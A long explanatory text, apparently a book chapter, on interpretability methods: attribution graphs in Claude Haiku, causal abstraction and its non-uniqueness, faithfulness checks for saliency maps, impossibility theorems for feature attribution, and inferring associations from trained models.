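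Finally, researchers merge related internal features into groups called supernodes. Which features count as related depends on the prompt. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". Three internal features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. For a question about electronics, merging them might have hidden important differences between them.

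### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Haiku answers the question about Dallas. They found groups they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". "Dallas" also has direct connections to "Austin".

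The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku answered with words that weren't capitals.

The most informative experiment used a second graph, made for the same question about Oakland, in which a "California" group took the place of "Texas". On the Dallas prompt, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group. Haiku then output "Sacramento", the capital of California.

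If Haiku had only memorised "Austin" as the answer to such questions about Dallas, this swap should not have produced Sacramento. The result is therefore good evidence that a group representing the state affects the answer. But the direct connections suggest that Haiku also uses a shortcut, so it would be too strong to say simply that Haiku finds the answer by first identifying the state. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with shortcut reasoning.

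Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups and labels before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. However, they suppressed groups by setting activations to a negative multiple of their original values, and the transcoder never produces negative activations. The network's response to a state that never normally occurs may not show how it normally works.

### How much the graphs leave out

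Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is hard to quantify, and even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are the successes, so a graph for a new prompt is unlikely to be as clear as the one for Dallas.

Freezing the attention patterns is a major cause of failure in these graphs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to an internal feature active on the correct option, but did not show how Haiku had recognised that option as correct. That step depends on which tokens the attention layers draw information from, which the graph does not explain because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

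Reconstruction errors can also hide the computation. When a user asked for malware in oddly capitalised, misspelled words, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on those words were error corrections. These have no labels or incoming connections, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive internal features, although a model may give an answer because something suppressed an internal feature that would have prevented it.

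Ameisen and colleagues also tested a transcoder without corrections. In an 18-layer research model, the version with the transcoder predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They excluded easy tokens, which the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

The corrected stand-in always matches the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, but it may compute that output differently. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to activations in both, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Their tests of merged groups are coarser and typically use the layer at which the intervention had the largest effect. These tests can confirm that a group matters without confirming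 every connection in the diagram.

### Letting a program form the groups

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs in a 2025 collaboration between Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the graphs to models that process both images and text, though human experts still derive the final account. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to an image generator. After pruning, its graphs had a median of 310 nodes when the target was an internal feature in the part of the network that handles the image, and 493 when it was in the part that handles text, so merging nodes by hand would be slow.

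Several teams have tried to automate that step. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups internal features by how they respond to a set of additional prompts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's ordinary units instead of a learned dictionary. It calculates which words of the prompt each unit depends on and which outputs the unit raises or lowers, then clusters units that are similar in both respects. Separating units with opposite effects matters because those effects would partly cancel out if an analyst changed the units together. With 16 groups for questions about state capitals, 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. The analyst still has to choose the number of groups.

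In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) take a simpler approach, giving a language model, GPT-5 mini, a short description of each internal feature and asking it to form the groups. This costs about five cents for a small graph, whereas annotating one by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. They tested the method on graphs from a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, for 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The intermediate step was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. GPT-5 mini found a group for this step in 97 cases. In two others it missed relevant features, and in one the pruned graph contained no relevant features.

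GPT-5 mini is also given the original question, and its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it could be biased towards finding a Texas group. Patel and colleagues therefore tested whether the groups affect the answer. Setting a group's activations to 0 lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. These changes are milder than the negative values used in the Haiku experiments, so they partly address the concern about testing a model in states that never occur.

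Patel and colleagues chose a well-understood task and counted only whether a particular group appeared, so the 97% doesn't show that attribution graphs now explain nearly every prompt. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found. The team also had the program annotate graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and used another language model to select the ten most promising, of which two were interesting.

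### When a simple model is true of a network

The swap from Texas to California tested one prediction of a simple model of Haiku, in which Haiku first finds the state and then its capital. Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition of when a simple causal model is true of a network. Such a model has a few variables and rules for how each depends on the others. It is true of the network if parts of the network's internal state correspond to its variables and swapping those parts has the effect that the simple model predicts.

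Suppose a neural network has learned to reproduce the hospital's risk score, and an analyst suspects that it first computes whether the patient has inflammation. The analyst runs the network on a referred patient with two negative tests, whose score is 3. She then replaces the activations that she thinks represent inflammation with those from an unreferred patient with a positive test, whose score is 6. If she is right, the output should be 10, the score for a referred patient with inflammation. An output of 3 would suggest that these activations don't affect the score, and an output of 6 would suggest that they also represent the referral.

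The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the simple model's prediction / all swaps

If the two match in 90 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 0.90. With only two equally common outputs, guessing would give about 0.5.

A variable may correspond to a direction instead of particular units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and then convert the result back into activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps and so assume that networks represent variables as directions, an assumption that the definition of causal abstraction does not require.

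### Several simple models for one network

More than one simple model can be true of the same network in this sense. For the hospital's score, consider two:

- Model A works out inflammation from the two blood tests, then combines it with the referral.
- Model B works out what the score would be from the second test and the referral alone, then adjusts it for the first test. If the first test is positive, 0 becomes 6 and 3 becomes 10, while 6 and 10 stay the same.

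Both give the right score for every patient. Suppose a layer of the network just stores the three inputs in three units. The output always matches model A if the analyst swaps the units for the two tests together, and model B if she swaps the units for the second test and the referral together. Both models therefore have an accuracy of 1.00 at this layer, although the layer computes neither inflammation nor a partial score. As with input groups, the result depends on which units the analyst chose to change together.

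*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they exhaustively searched small networks. Many incompatible explanations fitted a single network, and some explanations fitted random networks.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result. If alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, any simple model that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under certain conditions. The most important is that no layer loses information about the input. Each internal state still identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the simple model's variables itself and select an internal state that leads to the required output. The other conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that every layer can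 lead to every output, and that the network has room for the simple model's steps in the right order.

The hospital example shows why it matters whether a layer keeps all the information about the input. Suppose a later layer keeps only inflammation and the referral. Two unreferred patients, one with only the first test positive and one with only the second, then have the same internal state. If the analyst swaps in the partial score of a referred patient whose second test is negative, model B predicts 10 for the first patient and 3 for the second. No map can produce both results from the same internal state, so only model A remains. But Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models keep nearly all the information about their input, which makes it unlikely that a model like B can be ruled out this way if any map is allowed.

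Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps in practice. In one, language models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The simple model picks the name based on the order in which the two names appear. With a complicated map, its accuracy was nearly perfect even for a network with random weights, which could not do the task. In another, small networks judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which an analyst might take as evidence of where the network does the comparison, but the drop disappeared when the maps were non-linear.

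However, a simple model that copied the first object did not fit. It stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because even the non-linear map was not powerful enough.

### Replies to non-uniqueness

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, the accuracy of these maps broadly tracked how well the network did the task and approached 100% only once training had finished, so it could be used to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Sutter and colleagues accept that the restriction avoids their result, but they cite strong evidence that networks represent some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it.

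The theorem also proves only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the map or that the map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as extreme overfitting because it relies on perfect information about the network. However, the maps in their experiments did work on inputs held back from training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state in advance which interventions' effects an explanation should predict, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then compare it with alternatives, such as an explanation of an untrained network. If too many explanations fit because the allowed forms are too flexible, researchers would need to restrict those forms. If too many fit because the network has several routes to the same output, as Haiku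 seems to have for "Austin", they would need more targeted interventions. For the hospital's network, that would mean testing the later layer as well as the one that stores the inputs.

Williams and colleagues question whether there should be one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without calling any one level the true one, and they choose a level to suit their purpose. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, it isn't a defect that a larger dictionary splits "Texas" into narrower internal features.

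That answer is good when the accounts are compatible, such as when one describes the same steps in more detail than the other. It is less convincing for models A and B, which describe different steps, or for a network with random weights that can't do the task. An analyst who tested only the hospital network's first layer could still truthfully report that swapping the activations for the two tests changes the score as a change in inflammation would. But the stronger claim that this layer computes inflammation would be false.

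## Testing whether the finding is true of the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. There is a table of correct answers for the hospital's formula, but none for checking a heat map that suggests the ruler contributed most to a skin classifier's output.

Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that agreement with an expert supports an explanation only if the model already tracks the phenomenon. If a dermatologist outlines the mole and the map highlights the same area, the map looks right. But if the classifier relies on the ruler, a faithful map will disagree with the dermatologist.

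A better approach is to use the attribution to predict the model's behaviour, then check the prediction. If the ruler contributed most, for example, removing it should change the output more than removing any other group.

### Deleting and inserting the top-ranked features

In a deletion test, a program removes features in order of their attributions, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order, so a right ranking should also make the output rise quickly. The table shows both tests for the hospital patient whose inputs are all 1. The two blood tests are interchangeable, so the table covers every possible ranking.

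| Ranking | Score as features are deleted | Score as features are inserted |
|---|---|---|
| b, a1, a2 | 10, 6, 6, 0 | 0, 3, 10, 10 |
| a1, a2, b | 10, 10, 3, 0 | 0, 6, 6, 10 |
| a1, b, a2 | 10, 10, 6, 0 | 0, 6, 10, 10 |

The ranking a1, b, a2 does worst in the deletion test and best in the insertion test, because deleting one blood test has no effect while the other remains, but inserting the first one adds 6 points. If we treat the blood tests as one group, inflammation, the deletion and insertion tests agree. Deleting inflammation first takes the output from 10 to 3 to 0, and inserting it first takes the output from 0 to 6 to 10. Both results are better than those from putting the referral first.

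With photographs, the tester must also choose what to put in place of the deleted pixels. A black rectangle on a patient's skin has sharp edges and a colour that skin never has, so the output may fall because the classifier responds to the rectangle, not because it has lost the ruler. Shuffling caused the same extrapolation problem when it created patients with contradictory blood tests. The problem can also make a bad ranking score well, because deleting pixels scattered all over a photograph may spoil every texture in it and lower the output faster than removing the mole.

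Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that these tests make images increasingly implausible and outlier-like. In their own test, they filled each deleted region from a blurred copy of the photograph to keep the images more realistic. That helps, but a blurred ruler may still look like a ruler. Analysts can try several replacements and delete random regions of the same size and shape for comparison. If deleting a patch of plain skin lowers the output as much as deleting the ruler, the drop is not evidence that the classifier relied on the ruler.

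Deletion tests also favour attribution methods that calculate their scores with the same kind of deletion, as in the loan experiment, where marginal attributions did best almost by definition.

### Planting a known rule

Researchers can also create a task for which they know the right explanation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took images of handwritten digits and added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. Both were 99% accurate on test images. A faithful saliency map of the same image should therefore highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

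Both the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object. Guided backpropagation also calculates the gradient backwards through the network, but it sets negative values to 0 along the way, which gives cleaner-looking pictures.

They then paired photographs at random, for example an espresso from one list of objects with a baboon from another, and trained a network to name only the object from the first list. Again both methods highlighted only the espresso. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples, and this network was only 77% accurate, so we can be less sure what it relied on. Planted rules are also usually simpler than what a medical classifier learns, so a method that finds a large rectangle may miss something subtler.

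An analyst can plant a more realistic rule by skewing the training data, as Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei did to make a network rely on rulers. A method for detecting reliance on rulers should at least succeed on that network. An analyst can also alter the inputs of an existing model, as researchers have done by swapping the markers in chest X-rays.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

In an earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend at all on what a network has learned. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map after each step. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct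 labels. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change considerably in both tests.

Ordinary gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which scores regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual image. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative scores had almost no correlation with the original ones.

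The outline survives partly because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always score 0, so a white digit on a black background stands out whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model at all, can produce pictures much like some saliency maps. *CAMEO* explained its highlighted ruler by this resemblance to edge detection. Redrawing the map for a network with random weights is an easy way to test that explanation, because if the ruler stays highlighted, the highlighting can't come from anything the network learned.

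*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. But guided backpropagation had also found the right objects in the planted tasks, which would be odd if the method ignored the network. Yona and Greenfeld attribute the conflict to the choice of task. An ordinary image of a digit contains nothing else, so maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that a failed check doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights in general.

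Binder and colleagues found that passing the check also proves little. The usual similarity measure is close to its lowest when two maps are uncorrelated, so a map of pure noise gets an excellent result. In the hospital example, if we chose the attributions at random, they would change whenever we changed the formula, and we could wrongly conclude that they depended on it.

They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar to the original after layers are randomized. Randomizing from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact for a while, and if those layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can. Some networks also have connections that copy activations past a layer. In one such network, the outputs for 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated with the originals after Binder and colleagues randomized a layer, so a faithful map should not have changed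 completely.

Guided backpropagation substantially outperformed gradients and integrated gradients in their deletion test, the reverse of its result in the randomization check. Because the two tests disagree and deletion tests have their own flaws, neither is enough to rank the methods.

Researchers still use the randomization check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly after randomization, which makes it unlikely that the maps ignore the model's weights. The paper also takes the change as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because noise would have changed greatly too. A deletion test or a planted rule would be needed to support it.

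### The impossibility theorem

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not answer the question that a user has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which is a case or set of cases used for comparison.
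- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties under mild conditions. So does SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for single features, when it uses marginal replacement. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional replacement but have not proved it.

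The theorem assumes that features can vary continuously around the case in question and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with whatever behaviour is needed outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually this flexible.

To see the problem, suppose a model's only input is a patient's blood value. If the value is 5 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0.

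| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Falling near 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The attribution is 0 for all three models, so the patient can't tell from it whether a higher blood value would raise her risk score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem generalises this example. Take any two ways the model might behave near the case, and any rule for guessing from the attributions which one is true. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its chance of not reporting the second when the first is present. Taking each for the model where the rule does worst,

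sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also scores 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. This limit applies to a loan applicant who wants to know whether to raise or lower some feature, and to an engineer who wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output. The theorem shows that a Shapley value near zero does not imply that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took such values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured outcome.

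But a guarantee has to hold for even the worst possible model, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with how the output changed when they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

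In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, so the results are weak evidence about a group as large as a ruler. But the theorem extends to sets of features. Even a complete list of the members' attributions doesn't determine how the output responds when the set changes, so their sum doesn't either. Treating the group as one player doesn't solve this, because its value still depends on a comparison with the baseline rather than with nearby cases.

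Despite the theorem, attributions can still describe how the difference between an output and the baseline divides among features. For a linear model, they also correctly describe how changing a feature affects the output, and the gradient does so for any smooth model if the change is small enough.

For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature within some range, a program tries n random values and reports a response if the output changes by more than a set amount ε. It never reports a response where there is none. In the worst case, its chance of missing one is

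(1 − 2ε / (L × δ))^n

where δ is the width of the range and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. If the expression in brackets is 0.9, then 22 queries bring this chance below 10%.

In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a 1% change in the output with a probability above 90%, assuming a particular limit on the model's steepness. Testing a whole group can take far fewer queries because it doesn't require every combination of pixel values. The experiment that added six ruler designs to photographs of moles needed seven versions of each photograph.

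### Comparing with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

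Since the paper treats explanations as statistical estimates, it proposes a significance test. The analyst repeats the entire analysis on copies of the network with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. For attributions, the score could be their correlation with the measured effects of changing the features.

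The paper demonstrates this with probes trained on a network's activations. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT easily beat guessing at telling positive from negative, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random layers. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information was already in the representations of the individual words and remained after passing through random layers. Anyone who compared the probes only with guessing would wrongly attribute that information to the trained layers.

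BERT's later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random copies, so these results don't show that its trained layers add nothing about sentiment. The results also concern probes, so they don't measure how often claims about feature groups are false. Beating random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations may all pass it.

The paper therefore recommends that researchers also report uncertainty. An analyst could repeatedly resample the available photographs and recalculate the ruler's average effect on the melanoma score each time. If the effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.15, it would be premature to say that rulers raise the score. Repeating the analysis with different replacements and random seeds would show how much the result depends on those choices.

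### When agreement between methods is evidence

Another approach is to check whether different methods agree. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria. A method is robust if it gives similar explanations for similar cases or models and different ones for different cases or models. An explanation is robust if several robust methods with the same goal agree on it and don't also agree where they should differ. They count the failures in the randomization checks as violations of the first criterion.

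They allow exceptions and let the context determine how similar two cases must be. The hospital's model shows why this matters. Two patients without a referral both score 6, one with both blood tests positive and the other with only the first positive. Changing the first test to negative has no effect on the score of the patient with two positive tests, but removes all 6 points from the other patient's score. A faithful explanation of the first test's effect must therefore differ sharply between these two similar patients. If we treat the tests as a group, the group's effect is 6 points for both patients.

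Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Schuster and Boge cite evidence that SHAP rarely agrees with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs near a case. But SHAP compares the case with a baseline that may be far away, so the two methods answer different questions and can both be correct. The requirement that the methods share a goal is therefore essential, and it is stricter than it looks.

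Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose there are three feature groups, and each of two methods picks the most important one 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right group in 49% of cases and on a wrong one in 4.5%, so when they agree, they are right about 92% of the time. If a shared assumption makes them always pick the same group, they are still right only 70% of the time.

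SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near a case and any attribution value, some model has that behaviour while every complete and linear method gives that value. Ten such methods could agree exactly, and we still wouldn't know whether raising a feature would raise the output. The model's response to impossible inputs can also distort both permutation importance and marginal Shapley values. Agreement between either of these and a direct experiment with realistic replacements would be much better evidence than agreement between the two.

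Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness. Their study is purely conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to measure how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with correctness.

### A procedure for checking a claim about a group

Suppose an analyst suspects that a skin classifier relies on rulers. She could check this as follows:

1. State the claim so that it can fail. For example: "Replacing the ruler with skin lowers the melanoma score by at least 0.1 on average in this clinic's photographs."
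2. Fix the groups, the replacement and the threshold using one set of photographs, and test the claim on another.
3. Change the group and run the model. Use at least two realistic replacements, and also add rulers to photographs that have none.
4. Make control changes, such as replacing patches of plain skin of the same size and shape. The ruler's effect should be clearly larger.
5. If removing the group has little effect, remove it together with other groups that may carry the same information. Otherwise a duplicate, like the hospital's second blood test, could hide the model's reliance on it.
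6. If the claim came from an attribution method, test the method too. Train one copy of the classifier on data where rulers predict melanoma and another where they don't, and confirm by direct changes which copy relies on rulers. The method should flag only that copy.
7. Repeat the analysis on at least 20 copies with random weights. A trained model's output may really change with the ruler even if random copies respond as strongly, but in that case there is no evidence that training produced the effect.
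8. Resample the photographs to get a range for the effect, and compare the result with a method that answers the same question from different assumptions.
9. Report the result for the ruler designs, photographs and replacements tested, including any checks that the claim failed.

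## From the model to associations in the data

A claim about a feature group can pass every check in that procedure and still describe only the model. Scientists usually also want to learn about the phenomenon being modelled. For example, if a model relies on pupils' language grades to predict their mathematics grades, they want to know whether pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in the other. Two quantities are associated if knowing one changes what we should expect of the other. Freiesleben and colleagues describe how to infer associations from a trained model and estimate the error in those inferences.

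### Auditing a model and learning from it

An auditor checks whether a model works as it should by looking for bugs and comparing its behaviour with legal or ethical rules and with what experts already know. A scientist hopes to learn something from the model that experts don't yet know. In an early version of their paper, Freiesleben and colleagues describe this as a difference in attitude. The auditor is sceptical of the model, while the scientist trusts it enough to learn from it, so the audit has to come first.

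Auditing a model and learning about the world also require different facts. An auditor may care how the hospital formula responds to contradictory blood tests, but if no patient has such results, that response teaches a scientist nothing about patients. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that scientists use methods that account for the dependencies between features. They complain that current software often offers only the marginal versions.

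### Why the whole model can represent what its parts do not

Every element of Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon represents something real. The variables represent the two bodies, the equation represents the attraction between them, and the parameters represent properties such as their masses. Freiesleben and colleagues call such models elementwise representational. Their straight line for the Portuguese pupils is another example. If the line fits the data well, its slope of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91) directly describes how strongly the two grades are associated.

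The weights of a neural network have no such meaning, and Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that closer study would reveal one. Ordinary training doesn't require weights to have a meaning, and some techniques work against it, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit in an image network that responds strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They add that changing a unit generally doesn't affect the prediction in the way the concept assigned to that unit would suggest, and conclude that analysing single elements is hopeless as a way to draw scientific inferences.

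Groups of internal features may be more promising. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the "Texas" group for the "California" group, Haiku's answer changed as the labels suggested. But Freiesleben and colleagues require only that the complete model, as a function from inputs to outputs, represent something about the phenomenon, whether or not its parts are meaningful.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that wherever an opaque model predicts well, a model with meaningful elements can do about as well, which could be a reason for scientists to avoid opaque models altogether. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that scientists should prefer a model with meaningful elements when they have one, but point out that it can be hard to find. For the mathematics grades, even a linear model with all the features had a squared error of 12.4, compared with 8.9 for the network.

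### What the best predictor represents

What a whole model can represent depends on the error that training minimises. Suppose three pupils have identical features and mathematics grades of 8, 10 and 15. A model has to predict the same grade for all three. If it predicts their mean, 11, the average squared error is 8.67, and if it predicts 10, the error is 9.67. In general,

average squared error = variance of the grades + (mean grade − prediction)²

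so the mean always gives the lowest error. The best possible predictor under squared error, m, therefore outputs the average outcome among all cases with the same features. In symbols, m(X) = E[Y | X], where X stands for the features, Y for the outcome and E for an average.

Many classifiers instead minimise log loss (also known as cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If 30 of 100 patients with identical features fall ill and the model outputs a probability q of illness for each, the average loss is

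−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

This error is lowest when q is 0.3, so the best predictor outputs the true frequency of illness. The table also shows two other common measures of error.

| What training minimises | What the best predictor outputs for given features |
|---|---|
| Squared error | The mean outcome |
| Absolute error | The median outcome |
| Log loss | The probability of each outcome |
| Share of wrong labels | The most likely outcome |

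The last row shows why the choice matters. A predictor that only has to choose the right label would output "healthy" for all 100 patients, and would do the same if only 10 of them fell ill, so no analysis of its outputs could reveal the difference.

Any model that reaches the lowest possible squared error has to output these means, whatever its weights or number of layers, and a model that comes close to that error has to output values close to them. Freiesleben and colleagues connect a model to its phenomenon in this way, which is one response to what Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

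### From a question to an answer in four steps

Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate their method on data about 395 pupils at two Portuguese schools. To find out how language skills are related to mathematical skills, they use the network that predicts mathematics grades from all the available features.

The first step is to turn the question into an estimand, a quantity that one could calculate with unlimited data. Here, the estimand is the average mathematics grade of pupils with a given Portuguese grade.

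In the second step, the analyst looks for a calculation that would produce this quantity from the best predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues call the calculation a property descriptor. If no such calculation existed, there would be no point in trying to get the quantity from a real model. The network's predictions also depend on study time, absences and other features, so the analyst has to average over these. For a Portuguese grade of 12, she averages the predictions for pupils who have a 12, which requires knowing how the other features are distributed among such pupils. The calculation must also be continuous, which means that a model close to the best predictor gives an answer close to the right one.

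Third, the analyst applies the calculation to the trained network and the available data. Few pupils have very low or very high Portuguese grades, so Freiesleben and colleagues add six copies of the dataset in which they raise or lower every Portuguese grade by 1, 2 or 3 points. They justify this by pointing out that pupils' performance varies from day to day and that marking is inconsistent. The resulting curve suggests that mathematics grades depend on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17. But a pupil with a 12 now also counts as a pupil with a 9, so each point on the curve mixes pupils whose real grades differ by several points.

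The fourth step is to estimate how far the answer may be from the truth.

### The same calculation for a feature group

The averaging in the second step works for any feature group G:

E[Y | X_G] = E[m(X) | X_G]

The left side is the average outcome among cases with given values for the features in the group. The right side is the average of the best predictions for the same cases. The two are equal because each prediction is the average outcome of a smaller set of these cases, and averaging these averages, weighted by the number of cases in each set, gives the average outcome for all the cases.

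Suppose the hospital's formula is the best predictor of a measured outcome, and 80% of patients with positive blood tests have a referral. The formula predicts 10 for those with a referral and 6 for those without, so the group's average outcome is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If only half of all patients have a referral, marginal replacement would give 8, which is not the group's average outcome. The identity therefore holds only if the analyst weights feature values by how often they occur within the group.

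With photographs, the analyst would have to define X_G as the presence of a ruler and get someone to label the pictures. No two pictures have the same pixels in the region where a ruler might lie, so there is no set of matching pictures to average over. Freiesleben and colleagues consider translating between such concepts and raw pixels one of the most pressing problems in interpretability research.

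A scientist may also ask whether a group of features adds any information to what the other features provide. Freiesleben and colleagues test this by measuring conditional importance, using conditional replacement. The 90% confidence interval for the Portuguese grade's conditional importance excluded zero, so they reject the hypothesis that the Portuguese grade carries no extra information about the mathematics grade.

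This test is more robust than the averaging because it doesn't require a nearly perfect model. If the Portuguese grade carried no extra information, the replacement values would be related to the other features and the outcome in the same way as the real ones. Any model's expected error on new data would then be the same with either set of values. A genuine rise in error is therefore evidence of an association even if the model is mediocre, as long as the replacement values are right. But the absence of a rise doesn't rule out an association, because the model may have failed to use the information.

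With enough pupils, one could estimate the association without a model, by averaging the recorded mathematics grades for each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that such direct methods may be better for standard tasks such as estimating importance. A model helps most when features are plentiful but outcomes are scarce, for instance if the outcome is expensive to measure or lies in the future. The model can then predict the missing outcomes. Many scientists also already have a model that they built for prediction, and analysing it takes little extra work.

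### How far the answer may be from the truth

Two errors separate the calculated curve from the true one. The model error is the difference between the best predictor's curve and the trained model's curve if both were averaged perfectly. The estimation error arises because we average over a limited number of cases. More pupils without recorded mathematics grades would reduce only the estimation error. Reducing the model error requires a better model, which usually means more pupils with recorded grades.

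To measure the estimation error, an analyst can recalculate the curve on different samples of pupils while keeping the network fixed. To include the model error, she also retrains the network each time. The combined 95% interval at each grade is then approximately

calculated answer ± 2 × √(variance over retrained models and samples)

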